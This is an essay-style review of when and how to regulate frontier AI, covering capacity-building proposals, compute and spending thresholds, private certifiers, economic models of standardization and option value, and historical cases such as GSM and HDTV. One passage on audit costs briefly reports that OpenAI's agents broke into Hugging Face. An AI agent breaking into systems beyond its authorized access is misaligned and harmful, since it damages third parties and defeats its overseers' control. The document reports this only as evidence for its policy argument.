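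Artificial intelligence as a whole does badly on this test. Parson lists it among the loosely defined technologies that are hard to regulate because one name covers many activities with different risks. Particular dangers may do better. For example, security engineers know a good deal about how thieves copy valuable files and could apply this to a frontier model's files. They have much less experience with a model that pursues goals its developers never intended.

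A rule can also require developers to look for harm that nobody has identified yet. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials for new drugs. Congress acted after the disaster, so the example is poor evidence that legislators can write good rules in advance. But a requirement to test new drugs doesn't depend on predicting which drug will be dangerous or why, so it needs much less foresight than a rule about how to make a drug. Someone still has to know how to run a test that would reveal the harm.

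## The case for building capacity first and prescribing later

The US and EU governments are struggling to hire people who could run such a test on a frontier AI model. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now, but build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes clear that they must. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization that Winter directs.

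The argument has four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive before they start.

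Winter and Bullock largely agree with the people who would wait about the second assumption. They too think that governments predict technology badly and that rules are hard to change. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. They therefore want no detailed rules yet on how to build a model. But they disagree with the people who would wait about the fourth assumption. An agency that starts hiring only when a design has settled, or when the danger is unmistakable, may not be ready until years later, so they want some legal duties now.

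Winter and Bullock assert these long lead times more than they document them, but California provides some evidence. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how to select and regulate expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 gives the state until January 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. California may therefore take more than two years from the signing just to decide who is allowed to check an AI system. Legislators may have chosen generous deadlines, so this is better evidence of how long governments take than of how long the work requires.

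### What each measure keeps open

The word "radical" refers mainly to spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and effort on measures like these:

| Measure | What governments would do now | Later choice it keeps open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency duties | Make developers send sensitive safety information to an agency and publish the rest | Writing binding rules based on evidence about real models |
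| Whistleblower protection | Ban retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, even lawful ones | Stepping in over a danger that outsiders can't see |
| Technical hiring | Raise pay, speed up recruitment and form a reserve corps of private experts | Responding quickly and competently in an emergency |
| Evaluations | Fund government testing and independent evaluators | Tying rules to what a model can do |
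| Lab security | Write voluntary security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts | Holding back a dangerous model |
| Restraint in preempting state law | Leave state AI laws in force until a federal approach exists | Copying, replacing or repealing state rules after seeing how they work |

Lab security is the clearest example. A developer that keeps a model's weights secure can delay release until suitable protections are in place, but delay achieves little once a foreign government has stolen the weights.

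Whistleblower protection matters because dangerous conduct may be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law, so a worried employee might have had no violation to report. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks.

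### Rules that depend less on how models work

Even a light duty has to specify whom it covers, and early attempts to do so became outdated. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead, which would avoid the need to define the term.

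Like Leicht, Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute thresholds work poorly for models that gain ability from the computation they use while answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model of this kind released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. It is also unclear which computation to count. A developer may use a lot of it to generate training data or on runs that fail, and future models may keep learning after release.

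Legislators could tie the rules to dangerous capabilities directly, but researchers disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. The capabilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, a developer could escape the rules by not testing for them.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the rules would instead cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. The developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure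 in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

A government could adopt such a rule during an era of ferment, because the largest developers change more slowly than their designs. The rule's weak point is that it might not cover every developer it should. Developers might split their spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements. They acknowledge that they have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

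### Private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving technical standards out of legislation. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when users misuse their models. They would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

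Developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier. This could work while there are several certifiers of similar size. If one certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose so many developers to lawsuits at once.

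Ball has a less favourable view of the courts than Dickinson and Frazier do. He accepts that courts should handle most harms from AI, but not claims against developers for what users do, just as fraud victims can't sue the phone company. Protecting developers this way could leave someone hurt by misuse of a certified model unable to get compensation from anyone who can pay. Ball suggests that legislators could remove the protection above a certain level of damage, or replace it with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut.

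California started with a version of this plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, sponsored SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill included the presumption of reasonable care for certified developers, but legislators later removed it. The enacted scheme is voluntary, and developers have less reason to join without the presumption.

Other legislators prefer mandatory outside checks. A 2026 Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, defined partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. A revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

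Under any of these schemes, auditors need both expertise and independence. Ball expects some experts to come from the AI industry and possibly have a financial stake in it, and suggests making them sell their holdings or capping their share of a certifier's staff. Funding is also a problem. The evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of AI output to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paid for it, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

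### What the measures would cost

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place a negligible burden on AI companies and innovation. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though some wanted changes to the details. State transparency laws also place a fairly small burden on leading developers, which were already publishing similar safety policies voluntarily.

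Audits cost more, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge. Still, $400,000 is only 0.04% of the $1 billion in research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules would start to apply to a developer. The same expense could cripple a start-up, so the claim that costs are low depends heavily on the rules covering few companies.

Broad AI rules can impose paperwork on many businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it might have applied to a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Duties can also multiply across jurisdictions. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws partly because they would create a separate state regime while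 national and international standards were still developing.

Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost, but hiring can also slow innovation, since a researcher who joins the government may leave a laboratory. They argue that the spending would be worthwhile even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the stakes are so high. This resembles the precautionary argument that a small chance of catastrophe justifies almost any restriction, an argument they find unhelpful as a guide to AI policy. Their version is safer because wasted money does limited damage, but it gives a finance ministry no way to decide when to stop spending.

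The claim is convincing for reporting by a few rich companies but less so for wider audits. Winter and Bullock support it with examples rather than measurements of the effect on innovation.

### Powers that governments might misuse or lose

A libertarian might object that a government with new powers to regulate will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that it won't. He replies that companies may also benefit from a capable regulator, because without one, a sudden public demand for rules could lead to clumsy ones. In their joint essay, he and Winter add that most of their measures help officials learn rather than give them power to give orders, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

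They leave out wider emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them. As an example, they say the US Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. The example also counts against part of their reply, since they rely on the White House as well as Congress for oversight.

The opposite danger is that a government's capacity to regulate can disappear after an election, unlike an investor's option, which lasts until a date set in the contract. The Commerce Department, for example, abandoned its reporting rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

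### Whether light duties crowd out stronger ones

People who want strict rules may worry that companies will accept light duties to avoid heavier ones. Winter and Bullock reply that much stricter policies, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Supporters of those policies can therefore back the lighter measures and keep campaigning.

Recent state laws give some support to both sides. An early version of California's SB 53 required annual independent audits, but the version that passed in 2025 did not. Illinois then largely copied the California law and added audits, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lighter law seems to have served as a foundation for the stricter one. But the Illinois audits mainly check whether developers follow the law and the safety plans it requires, and developers write those plans themselves.

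### Choosing a trigger

The hardest problem is deciding when to move from preparation to binding rules. Winter and Bullock say that preparation may no longer be enough when transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't explain how officials would recognize that moment, and Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when it has come. Winter and Bullock also recommend "if-then" rules, which legislators write in advance and which take effect only when a specified event occurs, but they don't say what the event should be.

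In June 2026, less than two months after their essay appeared, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, said the time had come for binding rules. Dario Amodei had supported transparency laws in 2025, but he now wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the models for four kinds of risk, and governments could block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. When Newsom signed the auditor laws three months later, he was still calling on the federal government to set national rules.

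Developers also disagree about what should trigger the rules. Amodei would require tests for models above a compute threshold, despite the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, while OpenAI has asked Congress for "capability-based" requirements. A spending threshold determines which companies the rules cover, but not when they should become stricter. Deciding that probably requires some measure of how dangerous the models are, which again gives developers a reason not to look for dangers.

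Compulsory testing by outsiders would weaken this incentive, because the developer would no longer decide whether anyone tests its models. This is a strong argument for funding evaluators before writing detailed rules. But legislators would still have to choose in advance which test result triggers action. If they wait until the danger appears, they may lose Callander's race with the industry.

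## When waiting pays: economic models of timing

Callander's race is a verbal argument, so nobody can use it to calculate how long a government should wait. Economists have formally modeled a simpler problem, which is when to settle on one of several competing designs. In these models, waiting is worthwhile if people learn a lot from the competition and can still switch cheaply afterwards.

### Trying both designs first

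Choi (1994), in *Standardization and Experimentation*, models two users who face two incompatible designs over two periods. The users can agree on one design at the start, or each can try a different one and hope to converge later. Philips and Sony have done both. They developed the compact disc together, but later developed two incompatible formats separately, the digital compact cassette and the MiniDisc.

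Each design is worth either H or L per period to whoever uses it, with equal odds, and nobody knows which until someone has used it. Four other quantities matter:

- θ is the network benefit, which each user gains in any period when both have the same design.
- s is the switching cost.
- δ is the discount factor, the weight that users give to the second period relative to the first.
- ρ is the correlation between the two designs' values. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always equal.

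Suppose the users agree on one design at once. Each then expects the average of H and L, plus θ, in both periods. They never find out what the other design is worth, and Choi assumes that switching costs too much for them to gamble on it. If they try both designs instead, they give up θ in the first period but know both values by the second:

| What the users find | Probability | What they do next | Average payoff per user in period two |
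|---|---|---|---|
| Both designs are worth H | (1+ρ)/4 | Keep different designs | H |
| Both designs are worth L | (1+ρ)/4 | Keep different designs | L |
| One is worth H, the other L | (1−ρ)/2 | The user of the worse design switches | H + θ − s/2 |

Adding up both periods and subtracting the payoff from agreeing at once gives each user's gain from experimenting:

δ(1−ρ)(H−L−s)/4 − θ[1 + δ(1+ρ)/2]

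The first part is the expected benefit of switching to a better design, minus the cost of switching. The second part is the compatibility that users give up. They lose it for certain in the first period, and again in the second if the designs turn out equally good, because then neither user has a reason to switch. The formula holds as long as s is low enough that the user of a worse design switches.

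With H−L = 10, δ = 0.9, ρ = 0 and θ = 0.5, a switching cost of 6 makes the first part 0.9 and the second 0.725, so each user gains 0.175 by experimenting. A switching cost of 9 reduces the first part to 0.225, and each user loses 0.5. The break-even switching cost is about 6.8. Experimenting is also less worthwhile when the designs are similar. If the switching cost is 6 but ρ = 0.5, each user loses about 0.39, because three times out of four the designs turn out to be equally good and users have given up compatibility without getting a better design.

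Agreeing at once is like setting an early standard, and trying both designs is like following the waiting rule. The model therefore supports waiting where switching is cheap. That is a problem for the waiting rule, under which officials act once a dominant design has emerged, because in Utterback's account change has become expensive by then.

Users also converge less often than they should. The user of the worse design switches only if H−L exceeds s−θ. But the other user also gains θ from the switch, so the pair gains whenever H−L exceeds s−2θ. If switching cost 10.75 in the example above, the switcher would lose 0.25 and the other user would gain 0.5. A side payment would solve the problem, but Choi rules these out, citing a claim that they are much more common in economics journals than in industry.

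Users who foresee this failure may standardize early even when both would do better to experiment and then converge efficiently. Choi concludes that users left to themselves standardize early too often. In the numerical example, the problem never changes the decision, because it arises only at switching costs that make experimenting a bad idea anyway. It matters when the gap between two designs can take many sizes. If Choi is right, a government might do more good by helping people switch later, perhaps with a subsidy, than by choosing a design for them early.

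Choi also warns against judging such decisions by how they turned out. Trying two designs seems to have wasted time if they prove equally good, but if everyone adopts one at the start, nobody can show that it was a bad choice, because nobody learns what the other was worth. Case histories may therefore make early standards look better than they were.

### Acting just before lock-in

A government usually deals with many users who arrive one at a time, rather than two who can agree on a standard. Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, adapt a model by the economist Brian Arthur to this case. Each newcomer chooses between two standards. The one that suits the newcomer is worth 1 and the other 0, plus w for each person already using that standard. Once one standard leads by more than 1/w users, every later newcomer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer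 its rival. If w is 0.1, for example, this lock-in happens once the lead exceeds ten users.

One standard is better because it suits a majority of people, but the policymaker doesn't know which one. The policymaker can intervene once, by subsidizing or forcing the next few adoptions of either standard. An impatient policymaker, who cares only about current users, should back the leader at once, because each new user of the leading standard benefits the larger group. A perfectly patient policymaker, who cares only about future users, should wait until one standard leads by 1/w users and then steer half that many newcomers to the other. In the example, the policymaker would wait for a lead of ten users and then steer five newcomers to the laggard.

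Supporting the laggard can make the better standard more likely to win, even though the leader is probably ahead for a good reason. If the leader is better, it will probably win anyway, and if it is worse, the support gives the laggard another chance. By the formulas in Cabral and Kretschmer's proof, if w is 0.1 and the better standard suits 55% of people, that standard wins about 88% of the time without intervention and 93% with it.

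The patient policymaker waits to learn from people's choices. Those choices stop being informative at lock-in, because everyone then picks the leader regardless of their own preference. Even the most patient policymaker therefore acts before lock-in. If a dominant design emerges through this kind of lock-in, officials who wait for it to emerge will act after the market has stopped providing information about which design is better.

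Intervening just before lock-in is hard in practice because officials would have to know w, but acting slightly too early does little harm. In the example, intervening at a lead of eight instead of ten still raises the better standard's chances to nearly 92%. After lock-in, the lead grows with every new adopter, so the longer the policymaker waits, the more adoptions it has to force to reopen the contest.

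A policymaker's patience should depend partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which was likely to be used for decades, with digital audio tape, which was likely to be short-lived. They suggest that the best policy for moderately patient policymakers may be not to intervene. They also note that governments can tip a contest between technologies just by making purchases, as the US Navy did when it chose a submarine reactor. In the 1970s the US Air Force ordered about sixty tankers based on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which kept the airliner, a competitor of Boeing's 747, in production longer.

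### Adding harm to bystanders

Both models concern compatibility standards, so only the users can lose by waiting. The models alone therefore can't show that a government should wait before writing a safety rule.

A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, adds the missing harm. Waiting is better if

qE > H' + λR

where q is the chance that an early rule is wrong and E is the cost of that mistake. H' is the harm that occurs during the wait, λ is the chance that the design locks in before officials act, and R is the added cost of changing it later. The left side is what the government saves by waiting, and the right side is what it pays.

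Suppose q = 0.5, E = 20, H' = 2 and R = 15. The left side is then 10. If λ is 0.2, the right side is 2 + 3 = 5, so the government should wait. If λ is 0.7, the right side is 2 + 10.5 = 12.5, so it should act now. The answer changes when λ passes about 0.53. Two people who agree about how often early rules fail can therefore still disagree about timing if they disagree about lock-in.

This version is too favourable to waiting in one way, because it assumes officials will know the right rule by the end. If they would still have a 30% chance of getting it wrong, waiting would cut the expected cost of error only from 10 to 6. That saving of 4 is less than the 5 that waiting costs even when λ is 0.2, so they should act now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point more generally, saying that delay gains nothing unless further information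 can resolve the uncertainty.

The inequality can also make early rules look worse than they are. E may be small if an agency can withdraw a bad rule quickly, as the FCC did with its colour television standard.

### Which choice is harder to undo

The idea behind λR comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain and nobody can restore it once it is developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make such choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

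Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a clear derivation. A government can develop a tract of wild land now or later, but it can't reverse the development. Call the land's future value P if the government preserves it and D if the government develops it. If officials leave the land alone for now but learn nothing, they will later pick whichever option has the higher average value. If they learn the true values first, they can pick whichever option is really better. The option value is the difference:

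E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here E[...] means the average over all possibilities, not the cost E in the earlier inequality. The option value is never negative, because officials can ignore what they learn.

Their partly hypothetical example is a remote part of Mexico where searchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn, which breeders might use to create a new crop. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but the option value is $0.328 billion. The government should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

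In these examples, development is the irreversible step, so option value is a reason to delay it. The International Center for Law & Economics uses option value to argue for delaying AI regulation instead. Either argument can be sound, depending on whether the development or the regulation is harder to undo.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that officials learn from research on the wild plant, which doesn't require developing the land, so delaying the project doesn't reduce what they learn. When people learn about a technology mainly by using it, as Choi and Callander assume, holding it back would slow the learning too.

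In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. A government can spend $2 billion now to end a source of pollution, with no way to recover the money, or it can wait ten years and decide then. The pollution accumulates and decays by only 2% a year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years it will do either $10 or $30, with equal odds.

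The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because it prevents $2.5 billion of damage and costs $2 billion. But waiting is better by $0.087 billion, because the government saves the expense if the damage turns out to be low. When Pindyck makes the damage harder to reverse by assuming that pollution decays at 1% a year, acting at once is better by $0.162 billion.

Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this model. If the damage per ton will be either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is unchanged, but waiting in the original case becomes better by $0.506 billion. The government will adopt the policy after ten years if the news is bad, so the benefit of waiting is the money it saves if the news is good. The better that news is, the more the government would have regretted acting early.

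This result counts against the view that ignorance about harm is itself a reason for precaution. But it assumes that the government can still act at the same cost after ten years. By Pindyck's formulas, the original advantage of waiting disappears if the policy will cost about 13% more by then, or if repealing it after good news would recover about three quarters of the money. The case for waiting here is therefore fragile, and it depends on the two premises people disagree about most: that late action is still affordable and that early action is hard to undo.

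*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, draws on earlier research to warn that not every decision that can be postponed is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful decision to make at the end. A regulator in Callander's race may lack the credible right to act, and one who faces a catastrophic risk has no limit on the loss. The study also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A firm that only waits stays flexible but gains no capability of its own. Winter and Bullock make a similar complaint about governments.

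*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models technologies such as generative AI, finds that adopting a technology gradually while society learns about the risks is better than allowing it everywhere or banning it. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Rinehart used rapid progress to argue for deferring rules. But firms that don't bear all of the damage won't choose the best pace themselves, so deferring rules may be incompatible with slow adoption.

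### How common is harmful lock-in?

Economists have argued for decades about whether markets get stuck with bad designs. Arthur gave an influential example of how they could. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, while technology B would give only 4. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to the payoff for A and 3 for B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 after the same number.

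Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that this is unlikely if anyone knows the payoffs. An owner of B could charge the first users less than cost and recover the money from later ones. They accept that old choices often persist, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes because people made a mistake they couldn't have foreseen. But they doubt that markets often produce avoidable mistakes, in which people fail to take a better option that is known and feasible. Someone could usually profit by preventing such a mistake.

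Their main example is the contest between video recorder formats. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA then launched a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers abandoned the early leader for a format that suited them better. This is good evidence that a head start doesn't always lead to lock-in, though a two-year lead in a new market may have been too small to cause it.

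The evidence on the QWERTY keyboard is less one-sided. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard example of lock-in, citing US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout recovered the cost within ten days. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis checked this evidence and found that the Navy's methods were poor and that Dvorak, who owned the patent, may have helped run the tests. They also found that a more careful government study in 1956 had concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

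But Puffert, an economic historian who has surveyed the dispute, points out that the critics didn't answer David's account of how QWERTY won. Typing schools taught touch-typing on it first, so offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, and new typists learned what offices had. The critics have therefore cast serious doubt on the claim that QWERTY is much worse than the alternative, but not on the claim that its success was partly an accident.

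Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, goes further and calls lock-in rare. He argues that consumers and firms coordinate their choices, that network effects exist mainly in information technology, communications and some electronics, and that firms in those industries make their products work together when that is efficient. AI belongs to those industries, so the rarity of network effects elsewhere gives little reason to expect AI to avoid lock-in. Lock-in also has other sources. Puffert notes that railways replace track and rolling stock at different times, and each new piece has to fit the old ones, so a track gauge can outlive all the original equipment.

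David's reply in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) is mainly about the burden of proof. Economic theory gives no reason to expect markets to choose the best design when a design becomes more valuable as more people use it, so David thinks the sceptics should have to show that the outcome was good. He also finds it circular for them to conclude that no serious mistake exists because nobody has made money by correcting one.

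David adds that a bad choice can be costly even if switching today isn't worthwhile, because people have been paying to work around it all along. He cites the millennium bug, the failure of old software to handle dates after 1999, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. The point is a useful correction, but it doesn't show how often harmful lock-in occurs, and demanding proof from the other side doesn't establish the size of λ.

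Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker for safety rules than for keyboards or video recorders because it relies on someone profiting from the better design. The owner of a safer boiler design can charge buyers more, but can't charge the neighbours it protects from injury. The market may therefore fail to replace a dangerous design even when everyone knows of a safer one.

The mistakes they accept as common also matter to a regulator. They don't consider it inefficient when people choose a design sensibly, discover a problem later and find the design expensive to change. But R can be large in such a case, as it was for Collingridge's car, and so can the harm to other people.

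## What happened when earlier technologies were regulated early or late

The models can't show how often early rules turn out wrong or what it costs to change a design late. People on both sides answer these historical questions with a handful of well-known cases. In some, the rules came before any design had settled, while the rules for American cars came about 40 years after one had.

| Case | When a design settled | When the main rules came |
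|---|---|---|
| Second-generation mobile phones | After Europe had committed to one; several competed in the US | Europe 1987; the US set no standard |
| High-definition television | About 1991, when nearly all the US contenders were digital | Japan and Europe in the 1980s; the US in 1996 |
| Steamboat boilers, US | By the 1820s | 1838 and 1852 |
| Cars, US | By the mid-1920s | 1966 |
| Light-water reactors, US | By the mid-1960s | Emergency cooling criteria, 1971–74 |
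| Road locomotives, Britain | Steam traction engines about 1860; cars decades later | 1865 |
| Digital audio recorders, US | Never | 1992 |

### Mobile phones

GSM, Europe's standard for second-generation (digital) mobile phones, is the best-known success for an early mandate. Europe and the United States had taken the opposite approaches in the previous generation. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) recounts that the FCC approved one analogue system for the whole United States in the early 1980s. Most European countries had their own systems, often incompatible with their neighbours', so Europeans had trouble using their phones outside their own network's area.

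European telephone administrations began work on a common digital mobile system in 1982, and governments committed to it before engineers had finished the specification. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve parts of the 900 MHz radio band exclusively for the new service by January 1991. It described the service mostly by what it had to do, which was to follow a common specification, carry voice digitally and let a subscriber from one member state use it in any other. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy the system, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) later completed the technical details.

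By the end of 1993, GSM had more than a million users. The FCC didn't finish its first auction of spectrum for the new digital services until March 1995, by which time every country in Europe had a GSM operator. The FCC let the winning bidders choose their technology, and four incompatible ones competed: GSM, TDMA, iDEN and CDMA.

Europe then pulled far ahead. According to the FCC's *Seventh Report* (2002), Western Europe had 74.3 mobile subscriptions per 100 people at the end of 2001, and the United States had about 45. But it isn't clear how much of this lead came from the common standard. OECD figures in GlobalSpec's *Introduction to 3G Mobile Communications* show that Finland, Norway and Sweden had at least twice as many subscribers per head as the United States in 1990, before any GSM network opened. Britain and Italy had GSM for years without overtaking the United States. In 1996 the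 United States had 16.3 subscribers per 100 people, Britain 11.7 and Italy 11.2. Italy caught up only in 1997 and Britain in 1998.

The European totals were also somewhat inflated, because operators kept counting prepaid customers who had moved to a rival. Analysts who corrected for this cut the 2001 figure for Britain from 79% to 72% and for Germany from 68% to 62%. American subscribers also used their phones much more, averaging 338 minutes a month against 130 in Western Europe. Averaged over the whole population, that is about 150 minutes a month per American and under 100 per Western European. Americans also paid less per minute, $0.16 against $0.22, which the FCC attributes partly to stronger competition and partly to who pays for incoming calls.

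Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2001), in *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks*, tried to isolate the effect of the standard by comparing subscriber numbers in 25 developed countries from 1994 to 1999, controlling for price, income, population and other factors. Countries with several incompatible digital standards had, if anything, slightly faster adoption, though the result was on the border of statistical significance. They suggest that Europe had an early lead because it started earlier. The paper is a preliminary draft, and a regression on 25 countries can't separate the effect of the standard from everything else that differed between them. Gruber and Verboven reach a similar view, that the benefits of competition between digital systems offset the network advantages of having only one.

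The mandate's greatest benefit was better roaming. Cabral and Kretschmer judge that roaming was clearly better in Europe at first, but nearly seamless in both places by the mid-2000s. Adoption also converged, and RCR Wireless News' *FCC: Wireless is competitive* (2006) reports a US adoption rate of 71%. American customers therefore had patchy coverage for some years, but most of the disadvantage then disappeared.

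In return, the United States got a better technology for the next generation. In October 2000, CDMA had only 13% of the world's digital subscribers, while GSM had 67%. Yet both of the main third-generation standards, CDMA2000 and the European-backed WCDMA, used coding methods derived from CDMA. CDMA could be proven in practice despite GSM's early lead because one large market had stayed open to it. If the FCC had also chosen GSM in the late 1980s, there might have been no large market in which to prove CDMA.

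Europe tried to repeat its earlier success with a third-generation mobile standard, WCDMA, but had more difficulty. ETSI approved WCDMA in 1999, before anyone had a working version, under voting rules that gave more weight to companies with large European sales. The EU wanted third-generation services running by the end of 2002, but no operator in a member country met that date with WCDMA. By January 2003, the rival standard CDMA2000 had nearly 32 million subscribers worldwide, while WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned at the time that locking operators into WCDMA could be a very costly mistake.

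That warning now looks too pessimistic. *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition* (Friesenbichler, 2013) cites an industry association's figures that by 2010 more than 5 billion subscribers, about 80% of the world market, used technologies from the GSM family. But part of the 1987 decision was slow to undo. The 900 MHz band stayed reserved for GSM until *Directive 2009/114/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) opened it to third-generation systems, although the Council of the European Communities had asked for a report by the end of 1996 on how the 1987 directive was working. The reservation lasted 22 years, about eight of them after the first WCDMA network opened in Japan. American operators had been free to convert their old analogue spectrum to digital service since 1995.

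Friesenbichler doubts that other governments can repeat GSM's success. The standard came at an unusually good moment, when engineers could include existing technical solutions in it and nobody had yet invested heavily in a rival. Almost every important European firm, from handset makers to network operators, took part. Pelkmans (2001), in *The GSM standard*, also credits coordination between public and private bodies. China's own standard, TD-SCDMA, was less successful despite heavy government support. It won international approval in 1999, reached the market nine years later and, in Friesenbichler's account, never attracted enough users to sustain itself.

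### High-definition television

High-definition television (HDTV) is the usual example of an early choice that went wrong. Farrell and Shapiro (1992), in *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television*, recount its history up to when the United States was testing candidate standards.

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began developing HDTV in the late 1960s and started experimental broadcasts in 1979. It chose an analogue system, HiVision, early on and spent about $150 million on the basic technology. Japanese firms and the government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion, including related work. By November 1991 HiVision was on the air for eight hours a day, but few people could afford a set. Early sets had cost $15,000 to $30,000, and Sharp's new consumer model still cost about $8,000.

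European governments rejected Japan's high-definition television system in 1986 and backed a different analogue one, HD-MAC. The European Community gave the project $180 million, and the electronics firms Philips and Thomson planned to spend $3.8 billion by 1995. Officials first proposed requiring all new satellite services to use the MAC family of standards. Broadcasters objected that the receivers were expensive and that HD-MAC would be out of date before it arrived, so officials turned to subsidies instead.

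The United States was slower, due less to good judgment than to local television stations, which saw HDTV as a cost with no extra revenue and encouraged delay. They became interested mainly when the FCC considered giving unused television spectrum to mobile phones. In 1987 they asked the commission to act on HDTV, and the commission froze the reallocation. It then required any new system to fit into an ordinary 6 MHz television channel, although an uncompressed HDTV signal needs about 30 MHz.

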